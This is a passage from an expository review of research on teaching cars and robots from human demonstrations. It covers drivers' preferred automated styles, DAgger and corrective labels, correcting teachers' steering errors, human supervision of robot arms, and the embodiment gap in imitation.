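Haselberger and colleagues secretly recorded 32 people's steering and played it back unchanged, without the smoothing that may have made the other replays harder to recognize. Only 18% of participants said they had clearly recognized their own steering, while 59% noticed some similarity and 23% noticed none. When participants had to choose one of four labels straight after each ride, they called the replay "similar to mine" 48% of the time.

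People seem to know more about their driving in general. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, asked 42 drivers to rate themselves from calm to sporty, then measured how they drove on a German motorway. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's tau) was 0.49, which means that, ignoring ties, the more aggressive driver also gave the sportier self-rating in about three out of four pairs.

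On average, the same drivers rated their own sportiness at 2.62 out of 5 but thought a passenger would rate it at 2.90. A person can therefore know they drive fast and still not recognize their own driving from the passenger seat, where the same bend feels faster.

### What people say they want

For *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?* (2021), Craig and Nojoumian of Florida Atlantic University asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. They scored each answer 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for aggressive. People's own driving averaged 0.48, and the driving they expected from the car averaged 0.38. Each score covered six questions, so the gap is roughly equal to choosing a calmer answer for the car on one of them, such as keeping to the speed limit on the highway instead of exceeding it by more than 5 mph.

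The survey also found that people want a calmer car, but its results don't fit Basu and colleagues' explanation that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. Respondents can only report how they think they drive, so if that explanation were right, the two scores should have been about equal.

*Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023) found a similar gap in another questionnaire. The 103 participants read short descriptions of road conditions and said how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to go. On highways, the averages were 118 km/h for themselves and 114 km/h for the automated car. Asking for both speeds one after the other may encourage people to give different answers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

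The gap depended on trust. For trust on a scale from 1 to 5, the researchers' estimate was:

Car's speed minus own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

Someone with the lowest trust would want the car to drive about 7.8 km/h slower than they do, and someone with the highest would want almost exactly their own speed. Trust explained only about 15% of the variation in this gap. Craig and Nojoumian found no significant difference between the two scores among people who trusted self-driving cars. Preferences might therefore change as passengers get used to the technology, and a style recorded in the first week could be too cautious a year later. However, neither study tested whether changing people's trust changes their preferences.

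### Calmer or just smoother

Haselberger and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that people can dislike their own driving. Their participants steered along a digitized rural road in a moving simulator while the car controlled its own speed. Afterwards the participants rode with a replay of their steering and with three computer-controlled styles. These were the average satisfaction ratings:

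| Style | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Passive (gentle in curves, moves away from oncoming traffic) | 8.3 |
| Centered (always aims for the middle of the lane) | 7.9 |
| Replay of own steering | 7.0 |
| Sporty (cuts curves) | 5.7 |

But a replay includes a person's mistakes as well as their preferences. Half of the participants had never used a driving simulator, and ten of the original 42 dropped out with motion sickness. Some of the others may have steered unsteadily because they weren't used to the simulator, then disliked that unsteadiness in the replay. The passive car might have won because a computer steers smoothly. A fairer comparison would keep each person's choice of speed and position but remove their mistakes, as Basu and colleagues partly did.

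The same problem affects a more recent experiment at the German Aerospace Center. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 14 people drive on a simulated highway and then adjust an automated car on a touchscreen until they were comfortable. With their chosen settings, the car drove more slowly than they had, kept a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, accelerated more smoothly and stayed closer to the middle of the lane. Participants could choose the following distance, but the car may hold that steadier lane position at any setting.

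Shah and colleagues also report that people's preferences were often the inverse of their own driving. This could happen even if faster drivers chose faster cars. Suppose one person drives at 130 km/h and chooses a car that drives at 110, while another drives at 120 and chooses one that drives at 100. The faster driver chose the faster car, but both people drive above the average of these four speeds, 115, and chose cars that drive below it, so each preference looks like the opposite of the person's driving.

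Limited ability can also make people drive more slowly than they want to be driven. Delmas and colleagues describe an experiment in which younger people preferred a car that drove in a familiar way, but older people preferred one that drove faster than they did. Age had slowed the older people's driving without making them want a slow ride, so a car that copied them would drive too slowly for them because of a limitation it doesn't have.

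Not every study finds that people want a calmer car. Vasile and colleagues predicted that people would prefer a car more defensive than themselves, but their results went against this. In their study, 42 drivers rode along the motorway in a cautious automated car and rated their comfort in different situations from −3 to 3. Drivers whose own style was similar to the car's gave an average rating of 2.26, while more aggressive drivers gave 1.83. But everyone rode in the same cautious car, so the result doesn't show that the aggressive drivers would have been more comfortable in a car that drove as they do, and they may have wanted a style between the car's and their own.

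People want more from a car than comfort. In the British simulator experiment reported in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) found that people judged a defensive, human-like style more comfortable, but thrill-seekers found an aggressive style more natural. A driver asked for "the style you prefer" could reasonably answer with either comfort or naturalness in mind.

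### Asking people to drive as the car should

Basu and colleagues warn against learning from demonstrations because people "can drive like they do, not like they want to be driven". Their experiment supports only the first half of that claim, because they told the students to drive normally and gave them no chance to show the style they would like as passengers.

Vasile and colleagues had 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drive a 71-kilometer motorway route out and back. On the way out, the participants drove without any instructions about style. At the turning point, the researchers asked them to demonstrate on the return leg how they would want an automated car to drive. They were to imagine a car that would let them do other things on the way, though it might sometimes prompt them to take over.

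The researchers scored the driving on both legs from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), using top speed, the typical time gap to the car ahead, how often that gap fell below one second and how often the driver broke the speed limit. The average was 0.38 on the way out and 0.36 on the way back, and the difference was not significant. Judging by the reported statistics, the true difference is probably less than 0.1, which is half the width of one of the paper's five style categories.

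So the instruction changed very little. In the experiments described earlier, by contrast, people took detours across a grid or gave up money when they knew that someone or something would learn from them. One explanation is that these drivers wanted a car that drove like them. Most already drove fairly calmly, with 25 of the 42 scoring as defensive or very defensive on the first leg.

Their later choices suggest otherwise. The automated car they rode in averaged 0.18, about half the score of their own demonstrations, and 26 of the 42 drivers included its style when asked which ones they would want in an automated car. They could pick several, so some may have liked their own demonstration too. Still, a car trained only on the return legs would have been much more aggressive than one most of them said they would want.

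Perhaps drivers find it hard to judge, while driving, how the ride would feel to a passenger. A driver knows when the next brake is coming, and a one-second gap to the car ahead may feel comfortable to them but not to a passenger looking up from a book. Motorway traffic also determines much of what drivers can do, whatever style they have in mind.

The ordinary leg always came first, so any effect of the instruction can't be separated from the effects of the direction of travel, changes in traffic and growing familiarity with the car. Employees driving their company's test car may also have driven more carefully than usual from the start, which would have hidden a difference. A better test would have half of the drivers demonstrate the car's role first, then have all of them ride in a car that copied each of their two recorded drives, without telling them which was which. If people preferred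 the copy of their role-acted drive, the instruction would be worth giving even if the average scores barely changed.

Some engineers treat a person's driving as a starting point. *MAVERIC* (2023) describes a system that learns someone's style, then makes it more or less aggressive while keeping its other features. It found that the style people preferred was related to their own driving and their personality. *Drive My Way* (2026) combines a driver's long-term habits with instructions for the current trip, such as a request for a more conservative ride. Evaluators watched short video clips to judge how the system responded to those instructions, so their scores are weak evidence of how the ride feels from inside the car.

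Other researchers have the car learn from moments when the driver steps in, as Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) did in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. People then react to a ride they are experiencing, so they don't have to imagine it while driving.

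## Correcting a car while it drives itself

The small errors that build up in behavior cloning are hard to fix with ordinary recordings. A good driver rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings seldom show how to get out of it. One solution is to let the car drive while a person shows, moment by moment, what it should be doing instead. The person has to act as the driver of a car that is already driving itself, which is surprisingly hard.

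### Why copied behavior drifts

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes the problem in a small drone that learned to fly between trees from recordings of a human pilot. The pilot steered around trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The drone's small errors sometimes left it heading straight for a tree, closer than the pilot had ever been. It needed to turn hard, but the recordings contained no hard turns.

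More recordings of the same kind don't help much. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) recorded a person steering a kart in a video game, on a track the kart could fall off. Training on extra laps didn't improve the cloned policy, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

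Their alternative is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The person does the task, and an engineer clones a policy from the recording.
2. The learner does the task using that policy. In each state it reaches, the person gives the action it should take, but the learner carries out its own choice.
3. The engineer adds these states and answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and returns to step 2.

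The person's answers in step 2 are called corrective labels. With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and didn't fall off at all after 15.

### How the errors add up

Ross and colleagues also worked out how badly each method can go wrong. Suppose a drive lasts T steps and each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean being off the road. Suppose also that, in the situations the person would get into, the cloned policy chooses a different action from the person with probability ε. Its total penalty can then be up to εT² higher than the person's. The T is squared because the car has T chances to make an error, and a single error may spoil every step after it.

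For DAgger, the limit is roughly uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person drives from then on. (The full formula adds a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the drive.)

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the cloned car's total cost could exceed the person's by up to 0.001 × 100² = 10. If a good driver can always recover from a wrong action at a total cost of no more than 2, the limit for DAgger is 2 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.2. On a drive twice as long, the limits are 40 for the cloned car and 0.4 for DAgger.

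These are worst cases, and using the same ε for both methods favors DAgger. Its error rate covers the situations the learner gets into, including emergencies, where the right action may be harder to learn. DAgger's advantage also depends on the driver being able to recover from mistakes. If one wrong turn puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The proof requires enough rounds of training and a type of learning algorithm that excludes most neural networks.

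*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which DAgger can get stuck. A car can only learn "always left" or "always right". The correct route is left at all three forks, but a car that goes right at the first fork has to go right at the next two to recover as well as it can. If the early data leave the car with "always right", the labels it receives on every run will be left, right, right. Two out of three labels are "right", so the car never changes. A car that could learn a different action for each fork would not get stuck this way.

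The guarantee also depends on the labels matching what the person would really do. If they don't, DAgger trains the car to copy the person's mistakes.

### Steering without feeling the effect

People normally steer by turning the wheel a little, seeing what happens and adjusting. In DAgger, the person's steering doesn't affect the car, so the person has to guess what each movement would have done.

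The drone's pilot found it easy to indicate left or right but hard to judge how far to turn, and often turned too far. The pilot also reacted late when the drone suddenly veered toward a tree. Ross and colleagues added a line to the video that showed roughly where the pilot's command would take the drone, and let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed. After three rounds of training, the drone no longer needed rescuing in an indoor test. In forests, it avoided more than 680 trees over more than three kilometers. A person's labels can therefore be good enough to train a drone, at least with these aids.

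Laskey and colleagues compared corrective labels with ordinary demonstrations in a pilot study. Ten Berkeley students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations using a game controller. They then trained the robot once with 40 more demonstrations and once with labels for 40 of the robot's own attempts. To give the labels, they watched each attempt at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved. The robots trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained with labels.

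The labels may have been wrong, or the robot's failed attempts may have put it in awkward positions that were harder to learn from. To check the labels, the researchers had five of the students operate the arm and then try to reproduce their own movements by labeling them. The labels had a correlation with the original movements of 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending or retracting it, so they accounted for about 36% and 5% of the variation in those movements.

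These students were acting out a role they had just performed in exactly the same situations, so not knowing the agent can't explain their failure. Some of the mismatch may come from switching from a game controller to a mouse. The researchers also didn't check how closely a second run with the controller would have matched the first. Even so, 0.22 is a poor result for people imitating themselves.

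Giving the person real control avoids the problem. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), DAgger's original labeling is too much work for a human expert in robotics. The survey describes a variant, HG-DAgger, in which the person chooses when to take over. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) used a similar approach to teach a robot to fold boxes and hang up jackets. An operator corrected the robot's errors in two rounds of 60 successful runs per task. When people take over, they can feel what their corrections do, but they have to recognize when to step in.

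### Learning a driver's errors and subtracting them

Random errors in labels do limited damage. When Laskey and colleagues replaced about 30% of the labels in a simulated task with random ones, the learner needed more data but still matched its teacher. A driver who always turns too far is a bigger problem, because every new label repeats the same error. But a consistent error is predictable, so a program may be able to remove it.

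In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) asked people to teach a simulated car to reach a large orange ball without hitting anything. Each person watched 16 prerecorded drives, some successful and some not, and turned a steering wheel to show what the car should have done. The first four drives were practice. For the other 12, a planning program found a good route to the ball from each point, and a controller calculated the steering angle needed to follow it. The researchers could then compare each person's steering with the calculated angles.

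They looked for two kinds of habit: turning too far or too little, and turning too early or too late. Take a driver who turns the wheel 50% too far and half a second late. On one bend, their labels might look like this, in degrees:

| Time in seconds | Controller's answer | Driver's label | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 60 | +40 |
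| 2 | 0 | 30 | +30 |

The average size of the error is 20 degrees. A car that copied these labels would start the bend late and then swing too far. Subtracting a fixed number of degrees wouldn't correct the labels, because the driver turns too little at first and too much later. But if the driver straightens the wheel after two seconds, each correct angle is the label from half a second later divided by 1.5. At one second, for example, it is 60/1.5 = 40. A program given the delay and the factor of 1.5 can recover the whole bend by reading half a second ahead in the recording.

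MIND MELD has to learn such rules from examples. It describes each person's habits with a set of numbers. A neural network uses these numbers and the labels just before and after a given moment to predict the error in the label at that moment, and the program subtracts the predicted error from the label. Another part of the network estimates the person's numbers from their labels and predicted errors, which makes the numbers more likely to reflect how that person errs.

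The researchers trained the network on 76 people. For each of another 42 people, they left the network unchanged and adjusted only the personal numbers, starting from the average, until its predictions fitted that person's labels on the calibration drives.

The corrected labels were 55% closer to the controller's answers in the first group and 37.6% closer in the second. For the driver in the table, a 37.6% improvement would reduce the average error from 20 degrees to about 12.5.

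The 42 people in the test group then taught the car a harder course using MIND MELD, ordinary DAgger and behavior cloning, in random order. With MIND MELD, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with behavior cloning. People gave the same kind of labels for MIND MELD and DAgger, so the correction probably explains the difference. MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger was also larger for people who tended to label late, as one would expect if the correction removed the delay.

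The 2.1 is better evidence than the 37.6%, because it comes from a course that wasn't among the calibration drives. The researchers measured the 37.6% improvement in labels on the same drives they had used to learn each person's habits. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) reports a pilot project in which labels from simulated teachers improved by 61% on the calibration tasks and 55% on new ones. The drop was small, but those teachers had been programmed to make the same kind of error every time.

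Even without correction, labels did better here than in Laskey and colleagues' experiment. DAgger got the car closer to the ball on average than behavior cloning did. Perhaps it's easier to label the angle of a steering wheel than the movement of a robot arm.

### What the correction needs

MIND MELD needs calibration tasks with known answers, but if a controller could calculate the right action everywhere, nobody would need to teach the car. The method is therefore most useful when engineers can solve simple versions of a task but not the full one. The *MIND MELD* project page describes a hypothetical household robot that learns a person's teaching habits as they teach it to move blocks, then corrects for those habits when they teach it to clean. The experiment didn't test such a large change of task.

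People's errors also have to stay the same for the correction to work. Schrum and colleagues assume that they do, but expect people's style to change over longer periods. Teachers also seem to adapt to what they see. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, people exaggerated their actions or changed their timing in response to a robot that only appeared to be learning. A driver who turns the wheel too far because the car seems slow to learn may stop when it improves. The program would then subtract an error the driver no longer makes, creating a new one in the opposite direction.

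A larger problem is that the program may treat a driver's preference as an error. According to the project page, the best label steers the car along the shortest route to the goal that avoids obstacles. A driver who wants to leave more room around obstacles may turn earlier than the controller, and the program could treat this as a habit of turning too early and remove it. The label would then be closer to the controller's output but further from what the driver wanted, so preference accuracy would fall even as the car got better at reaching the ball.

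This probably did little harm in the experiment, because the researchers had told people what the car should achieve. People also trusted the car more with MIND MELD than with DAgger and found it less work to teach, although they did the same thing in both cases. On a real road, people often want a different driving style from the one a controller would choose, so it would be safer to show the driver the original and corrected versions and ask which they meant.

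### Telling teachers about their errors

The program could also tell people about their errors and let them change their own labels. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023) built a system that learns how a person's demonstrations fall short and gives that person feedback. In a driving simulator, the system reduced two kinds of error in people's demonstrations. The car also learned new tasks better, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.045).

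The system can estimate a person's errors during teaching without knowing the right answers, which makes it easier to use on new tasks. It also leaves the decision to the person. A driver who is told that they turn early can carry on if they meant to, although in practice people may just assume the machine is right.

### When people step in

Methods like HG-DAgger rely on people to notice when a robot needs help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested whether they do with 60 people. Each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put colored shapes into matching holes, and pushed the arm onto a better path whenever they thought it was going wrong. Half supervised a competent robot, which would have succeeded 48 times without help, and the rest supervised a weak one, which would have succeeded 16 times.

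| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had expected the opposite pattern. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard than a weak one. Tiredness is a less likely explanation for the missed corrections, because people missed more in the first half of the session than in the second.

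Some learning methods treat the lack of a correction as approval. These results show that this is risky. With the weak robot, the average person left about five failures and 16 successes uncorrected, so roughly a quarter of the "approved" attempts were failures. With the competent robot, about 1% were.

However, the paper reports 4.1% for the weak robot and 7.1% for the competent one, and advises more caution about people's silence when the robot is competent. Those figures don't fit the error rates in the table. Unless the researchers calculated them differently from how they describe, silence is a much worse guide when the robot is weak.

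Wang and colleagues also tested whether it helps if the robot arm exaggerates its movements to show early on which hole it is heading for. This didn't significantly affect how accurately people judged when to step in, but with only ten people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

People also corrected the competent robot about a second earlier than the weak one when the arm took a direct path or exaggerated its movements. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), which draws on 3,585 corrections from 120 people, uses the timing of a correction as a clue to what the person wants. A system that does this should account for the robot's competence, or it may mistake a change in people's expectations for a change in their goals.

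### Asking about what a demonstration left out

Sometimes the teacher makes no obvious error but leaves something out. Suppose a person guides a robot arm three times as it carries a mug of coffee. They tilt the mug by only two or three degrees each time, but pass a laptop at 10, 30 and 50 centimeters. They clearly care about keeping the mug upright. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating too hard on the mug to think about it.

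*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method that looks for this kind of variation. It compares the spread of each feature, such as distance from the laptop, in the person's demonstrations with its spread in simulated demonstrations that either take the feature into account or ignore it. If a feature probably matters but the person seems to have neglected it, the robot says it is uncertain about that feature and asks for more demonstrations.

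Twelve people tested the requests with a real robot arm. In one condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without explaining why. In another, it first showed what it had learned so far, and in a third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers scored how well the robot's updated rewards picked out good paths, on a scale from the worst available path to the best. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no explanation and by 0.016 when it only showed what it had learned. People who had only watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

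Much of this gain depended on how the program used the new demonstrations. After an explanation, it used them mainly for the feature the explanation named, and used the old ones for everything else. When the researchers weighted all the demonstrations equally, the score in the explanation condition fell by 0.017. When they gave the new demonstrations special weight in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore help mainly by justifying the assumption that people were paying attention to a particular feature.

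The explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 preferred them. The researchers had also told everyone what mattered in the task and made sure the robot always named the right feature. Naming the wrong one could make people's demonstrations worse, because they varied more on the features the robot hadn't mentioned.

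## Teaching robots whose bodies differ from ours

People who teach a car to drive can use its own steering wheel, so it is usually clear which of the car's actions matches theirs. The match is often unclear with a robot arm, because a person picks up a paper cup with five soft fingers, while the robot may have two metal ones and no sense of touch. This difference in body, senses and controls between the demonstrator and the agent is called the embodiment gap. The virtual drilling task mostly avoided it because people only chose when the robot should drill. When the shape of a movement matters, someone has to decide what the robot should copy.

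### Which robot action counts as the same

In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe an imitator that watches another agent start from some situation and pass through a series of subgoals. The imitator must then find actions for its own body that start from a matching situation and pass through matching subgoals. This is difficult because "matching" can mean several things. If someone facing you raises her left arm, you could raise your left arm or, like a mirror, your right. If she unwraps a chocolate without tearing the paper, you could copy the careful unwrapping or just get the chocolate out.

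Very different bodies can still have corresponding parts. In experiments that Nehaniv and Dautenhahn cite, dolphins wiggled their fins to imitate a person waving their forearms, and used their tails to imitate the person's leg movements.

The formal version pairs the two agents' states and their sequences of actions. If state x matches state y, and action sequence s matches action sequence t, then the state that s leads to from x must match the state that t leads to from y.

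A gripper with two fingers shows how this can fail. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *EasyMimic*, use a simple rule to turn a video of a hand into commands for such a gripper. The rule ignores three of the fingers and uses the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

gripper opening = (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

Here d_min and d_max are the distances at which the hand counts as closed and open. The result is 0 for a closed gripper and 1 for a fully open one, and the program clips values outside that range.

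Suppose an engineer sets d_min to 2 centimeters and d_max to 12, and a person holds a paper cup 7 centimeters wide. The formula gives (7 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.5. If the gripper opens to 8 centimeters at most, half open is 4 centimeters, and the robot crushes the cup. Pairing the hand's closing movement with the gripper's breaks the condition because, although the movements look similar, the person holds the cup and the robot ruins it. With limits of 0 and 8 centimeters, the formula gives 0.875, which is an opening of 7 centimeters, so the robot doesn't crush the cup.

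Nehaniv and Dautenhahn measure how good a match is by adding up the error at each step. The error can count differences in actions, differences in states, or both, and the engineer can compare many steps or only the end result. These choices determine what the robot is copying. If the person was carrying a cup of water to a guest, three robots could each be right in a different way:

| What the robot does | Same motion | Same effect | Same goal |
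|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hand's path but crushes the cup | yes | no | no |
| Holds the cup by its rim and takes another path | no | yes | yes |
| Fills a glass that is already beside the guest | no | no | yes |

Observers can reasonably disagree about which of these counts as imitation. When someone is teaching a robot, the teacher's wishes settle the question, so this is a matter of preference accuracy. But a single demonstration rarely shows whether the teacher cared about the path, the cup or the guest. *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, describes JABBERWOCKY, a system that turns recordings of a person into robot actions and can use different measures of what counts as the same effect.

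Current robots copy effects much better than goals. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested nine models at four levels of difficulty. In one task, a person on video makes tea by steeping a tea bag. At the first level, the robot has the same objects in the same places, so it can copy the motion. At the second, the tea bag has moved, and at the third, the robot has loose leaves instead. At the fourth, it has only matcha powder, which it has to mix into the water. The models did about equally well at the first three levels and far worse at the fourth.

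Each task had only one substitution per level, so some of the collapse could come from particular objects that were hard to handle. Still, the collapse occurred across more than 50 tasks, from kitchens to laboratories. The models were not told how much their scene differed from the one in the video.

Models given the video also did better than those given a detailed written description of it. This suggests a performance carries information that is hard to put into words. However, the two groups of models were built differently, which could explain some of the gap.

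### Moving the robot's own body

A person can avoid the correspondence problem by moving the robot instead of their own body. As Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues (2020) point out in *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms*, the recorded movements are then already the robot's. There are several ways to do it:

- In hand guidance, also called kinesthetic teaching, the motors hold up the weight of the arm while the person pushes it through the task.
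- With a joystick or similar device, the person sets the direction and speed of the gripper.
- With a virtual reality controller, the gripper follows the person's hand for as long as they hold down a button.
- With gestures, a sensor tracks the person's bare hand, and the arm follows it while the hand is closed.

Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, compared hand guidance with a virtual reality controller and a spacemouse, a small joystick-like device. Twelve students, half of them experienced in training robots, tried all three. They needed less practice with hand guidance before they felt confident, and they found it less frustrating and less mentally demanding, though more physically tiring. Most preferred it for teaching an arm a particular task, but most said they would use one of the remote controls to collect a large set of demonstrations.

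To see which method trains the best robot, the researchers had one person, who had practiced all three methods equally, record 100 demonstrations per method for each of three tasks. Hand guidance gave the best policies for opening a drawer and for turning a glass upside down, where the robot succeeded 70% of the time. It did worse at pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitizer.

The pump is a problem because hand guidance records where the arm went but not how hard the person pushed. Suppose the arm's controller works like a spring and pushes with 5 newtons for every centimeter between the arm and its target. The pump takes 10 newtons to move. A person guides the arm until the pump is 3 centimeters down, and the robot records that position as its target. In the replay, the arm's push drops below 10 newtons once it is less than 2 centimeters from the target, so the pump stops after 1 centimeter.

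Li and colleagues had no force sensor. When a replay failed, they repeated it with the target shifted to make up for the error in the first attempt. In the example, the target would move to 5 centimeters down, and the pump would go down the full 3 centimeters. The second replay pressed the pump, but the recorded actions became jerky, and the robot learned less from them.

They also found that mixing a small number of hand-guided demonstrations with virtual reality ones worked better than using either kind alone, by 20% on average over two tasks. Hand-guided movements were more consistent, while the virtual reality ones covered more positions, which probably helps a cloned policy recover from small errors. For the glass, though, the mixture raised success only from 70% to 75%, or one more success in 20 attempts. One person gave all the demonstrations, and someone with more experience of virtual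 reality might get a different ranking.

Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, tested demonstrations by eight people, most of them new to hand guidance and nearly all new to gestures. The participants taught a robot arm to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measuring point with a probe and wrap a cable around a fixture. The robot replayed each demonstration, usually at least three times, with the objects in the same positions, and did not learn a policy.

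| | Hand guidance | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, successful replays | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Probe, successful replays | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Cable, successful replays | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| Peg, average demonstration | 17 seconds | 26 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Probe, average demonstration | 20 seconds | 39 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Cable, average demonstration | 24 seconds | 65 seconds | 75 seconds |

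The differences in time are large and consistent, but some of the differences in success are tiny. Each method had 16 cable demonstrations, so the five-point gap in success between hand guidance and the joystick equals less than one demonstration.

The joystick probably did well with the peg because the gripper only had to come straight down. It was more awkward when people also had to turn the gripper, because they had to split the movement into separate shifts and turns and think about which button did what. With gestures, the sensor sometimes lost track of the hand. People rarely misunderstood the task, and most failures were slipped grasps, badly aligned probes, unfinished wraps or forgotten last steps.

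Everyone found hand guidance the easiest method. Five people preferred it for future use and two preferred gestures. (The average ratings also fit seven answers better than eight, so one person may not have filled in the questionnaire.) Gestures were slow, but some people found them more natural than the joystick for final adjustments, and they are useful when it isn't safe to touch the robot.

All of these demonstrations used the robot's own body, so the arm had already made every movement once. Nearly half of the cable replays still failed, perhaps because a slight change in how the cable lies can spoil the result.

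### Wrong ideas about what the robot can do

Someone who acts as a robot has to guess what it can sense, do and learn. If they think the gripper can feel an egg, they may squeeze until the grip feels right and never show how far to close the gripper. Vanc and colleagues tried to prevent one such mistake by having everyone do the tasks with one hand before teaching their one-armed robot.

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, studied people's mistaken ideas of how a robot learns. In their experiment, 150 people taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle similar to sudoku, with pieces that differed in color, shape and size. In each of up to 25 lessons, the person showed the robot three pieces. If all three were blue, it learned "blue", and if they had three different shapes, it learned that shapes should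 differ.

People also typed what they were trying to teach, but the robot never received the text. A separate program compared the text with what the robot had learned. If someone wanted to teach "large" but showed three small pieces, the robot learned "small", and the program gave negative feedback.

One group received this feedback, a second heard only whether the robot had learned anything, and a third heard nothing. All three saw the robot try the puzzle after every fifth lesson. The average scores were 10.5, 9.5 and 8.9 out of 13. Feedback that takes the person's intention into account therefore seems to help, because someone in the second group who taught "small" by accident received praise and might have gone on teaching the same way.

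The evidence for that comparison is weak, however. The difference between the first two groups was barely significant in a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and would not have been significant in an ordinary two-sided test. The difference between the first and third groups was much clearer.

The paper is also unclear about how the program scored a partly successful lesson. In one example, a person wants to teach "different shapes and colors" but shows pieces with three colors and two shapes, so the robot learns only about color. The published formula divides the number of intended concepts the robot learned by the total number of concepts it learned, then subtracts the result from 1. That gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match, but the paper reports a mismatch of 0.5. The reported figure makes more sense, because the robot missed half of what the person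 meant to teach.

The first group taught better but didn't feel they understood the robot better. They rated themselves 2.1 out of 5 on having a correct idea of how it learned, slightly lower than the other groups. In every group, people tended to agree that the robot had "visual limitations", with averages from 3.6 to 3.8. The program registered any set of pieces that fitted a rule, so people seem to have blamed the robot's eyesight for lessons that failed for another reason. A teacher who blames its eyesight might waste time making the pieces easier to see.

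The review by Dallas and colleagues found that people adapt to robots that only seem to be learning. It also covers the opposite case, in which a robot learns but the teacher can't tell. Human teachers expect a pupil to change during the lesson, but many robots collect all the demonstrations first and learn from them afterwards. The teacher therefore sees no progress and doesn't know what the robot still needs to learn. In the studies reviewed, these teachers tended to give repetitive or overly cautious demonstrations.

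A visible response from the robot can help even if it has nothing to do with learning. In one of those studies, the robot didn't learn between demonstrations, but it moved to a new position for some people and stayed where it was for others. People whose robot moved thought it was more important to vary their demonstrations, which is usually better for training.

Dallas and colleagues base their conclusions about hidden learning on four studies, but the robots in those studies also differed in ways other than what they showed their teachers. Richter's robot had no body, so people couldn't have mistaken beliefs about one. Such beliefs probably distort demonstrations in a similar way, but it would be better to test this directly. Researchers could tell half of a group that a gripper can feel how hard it squeezes, tell the other half that it can't, and compare how the two halves show it picking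 up an egg.

### Learning from video of people

People who demonstrate with their own bodies don't have to learn any controls, but the engineer has to solve the correspondence problem, which is how to map a person's movements onto a robot with a different body. This approach has started to work surprisingly well.

Zhang and colleagues taught a robot arm four tabletop tasks from ordinary video, using equipment that cost less than $300. Their program sets the gripper's opening by a rule and takes the hand's position from a point near the base of the thumb, which moves less than the fingertips during a grasp. It also paints the hand in the video in random colors so that the model doesn't learn to rely on the look of skin.

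The team recorded 100 videos and 20 remote-controlled robot runs for each task. Robots got half a point for completing each of a task's two stages, and the researchers averaged the scores over ten attempts. Training on ten robot runs gave an average of 0.26, and 20 runs gave 0.51. Training on human video and a small amount of robot data gave 0.88.

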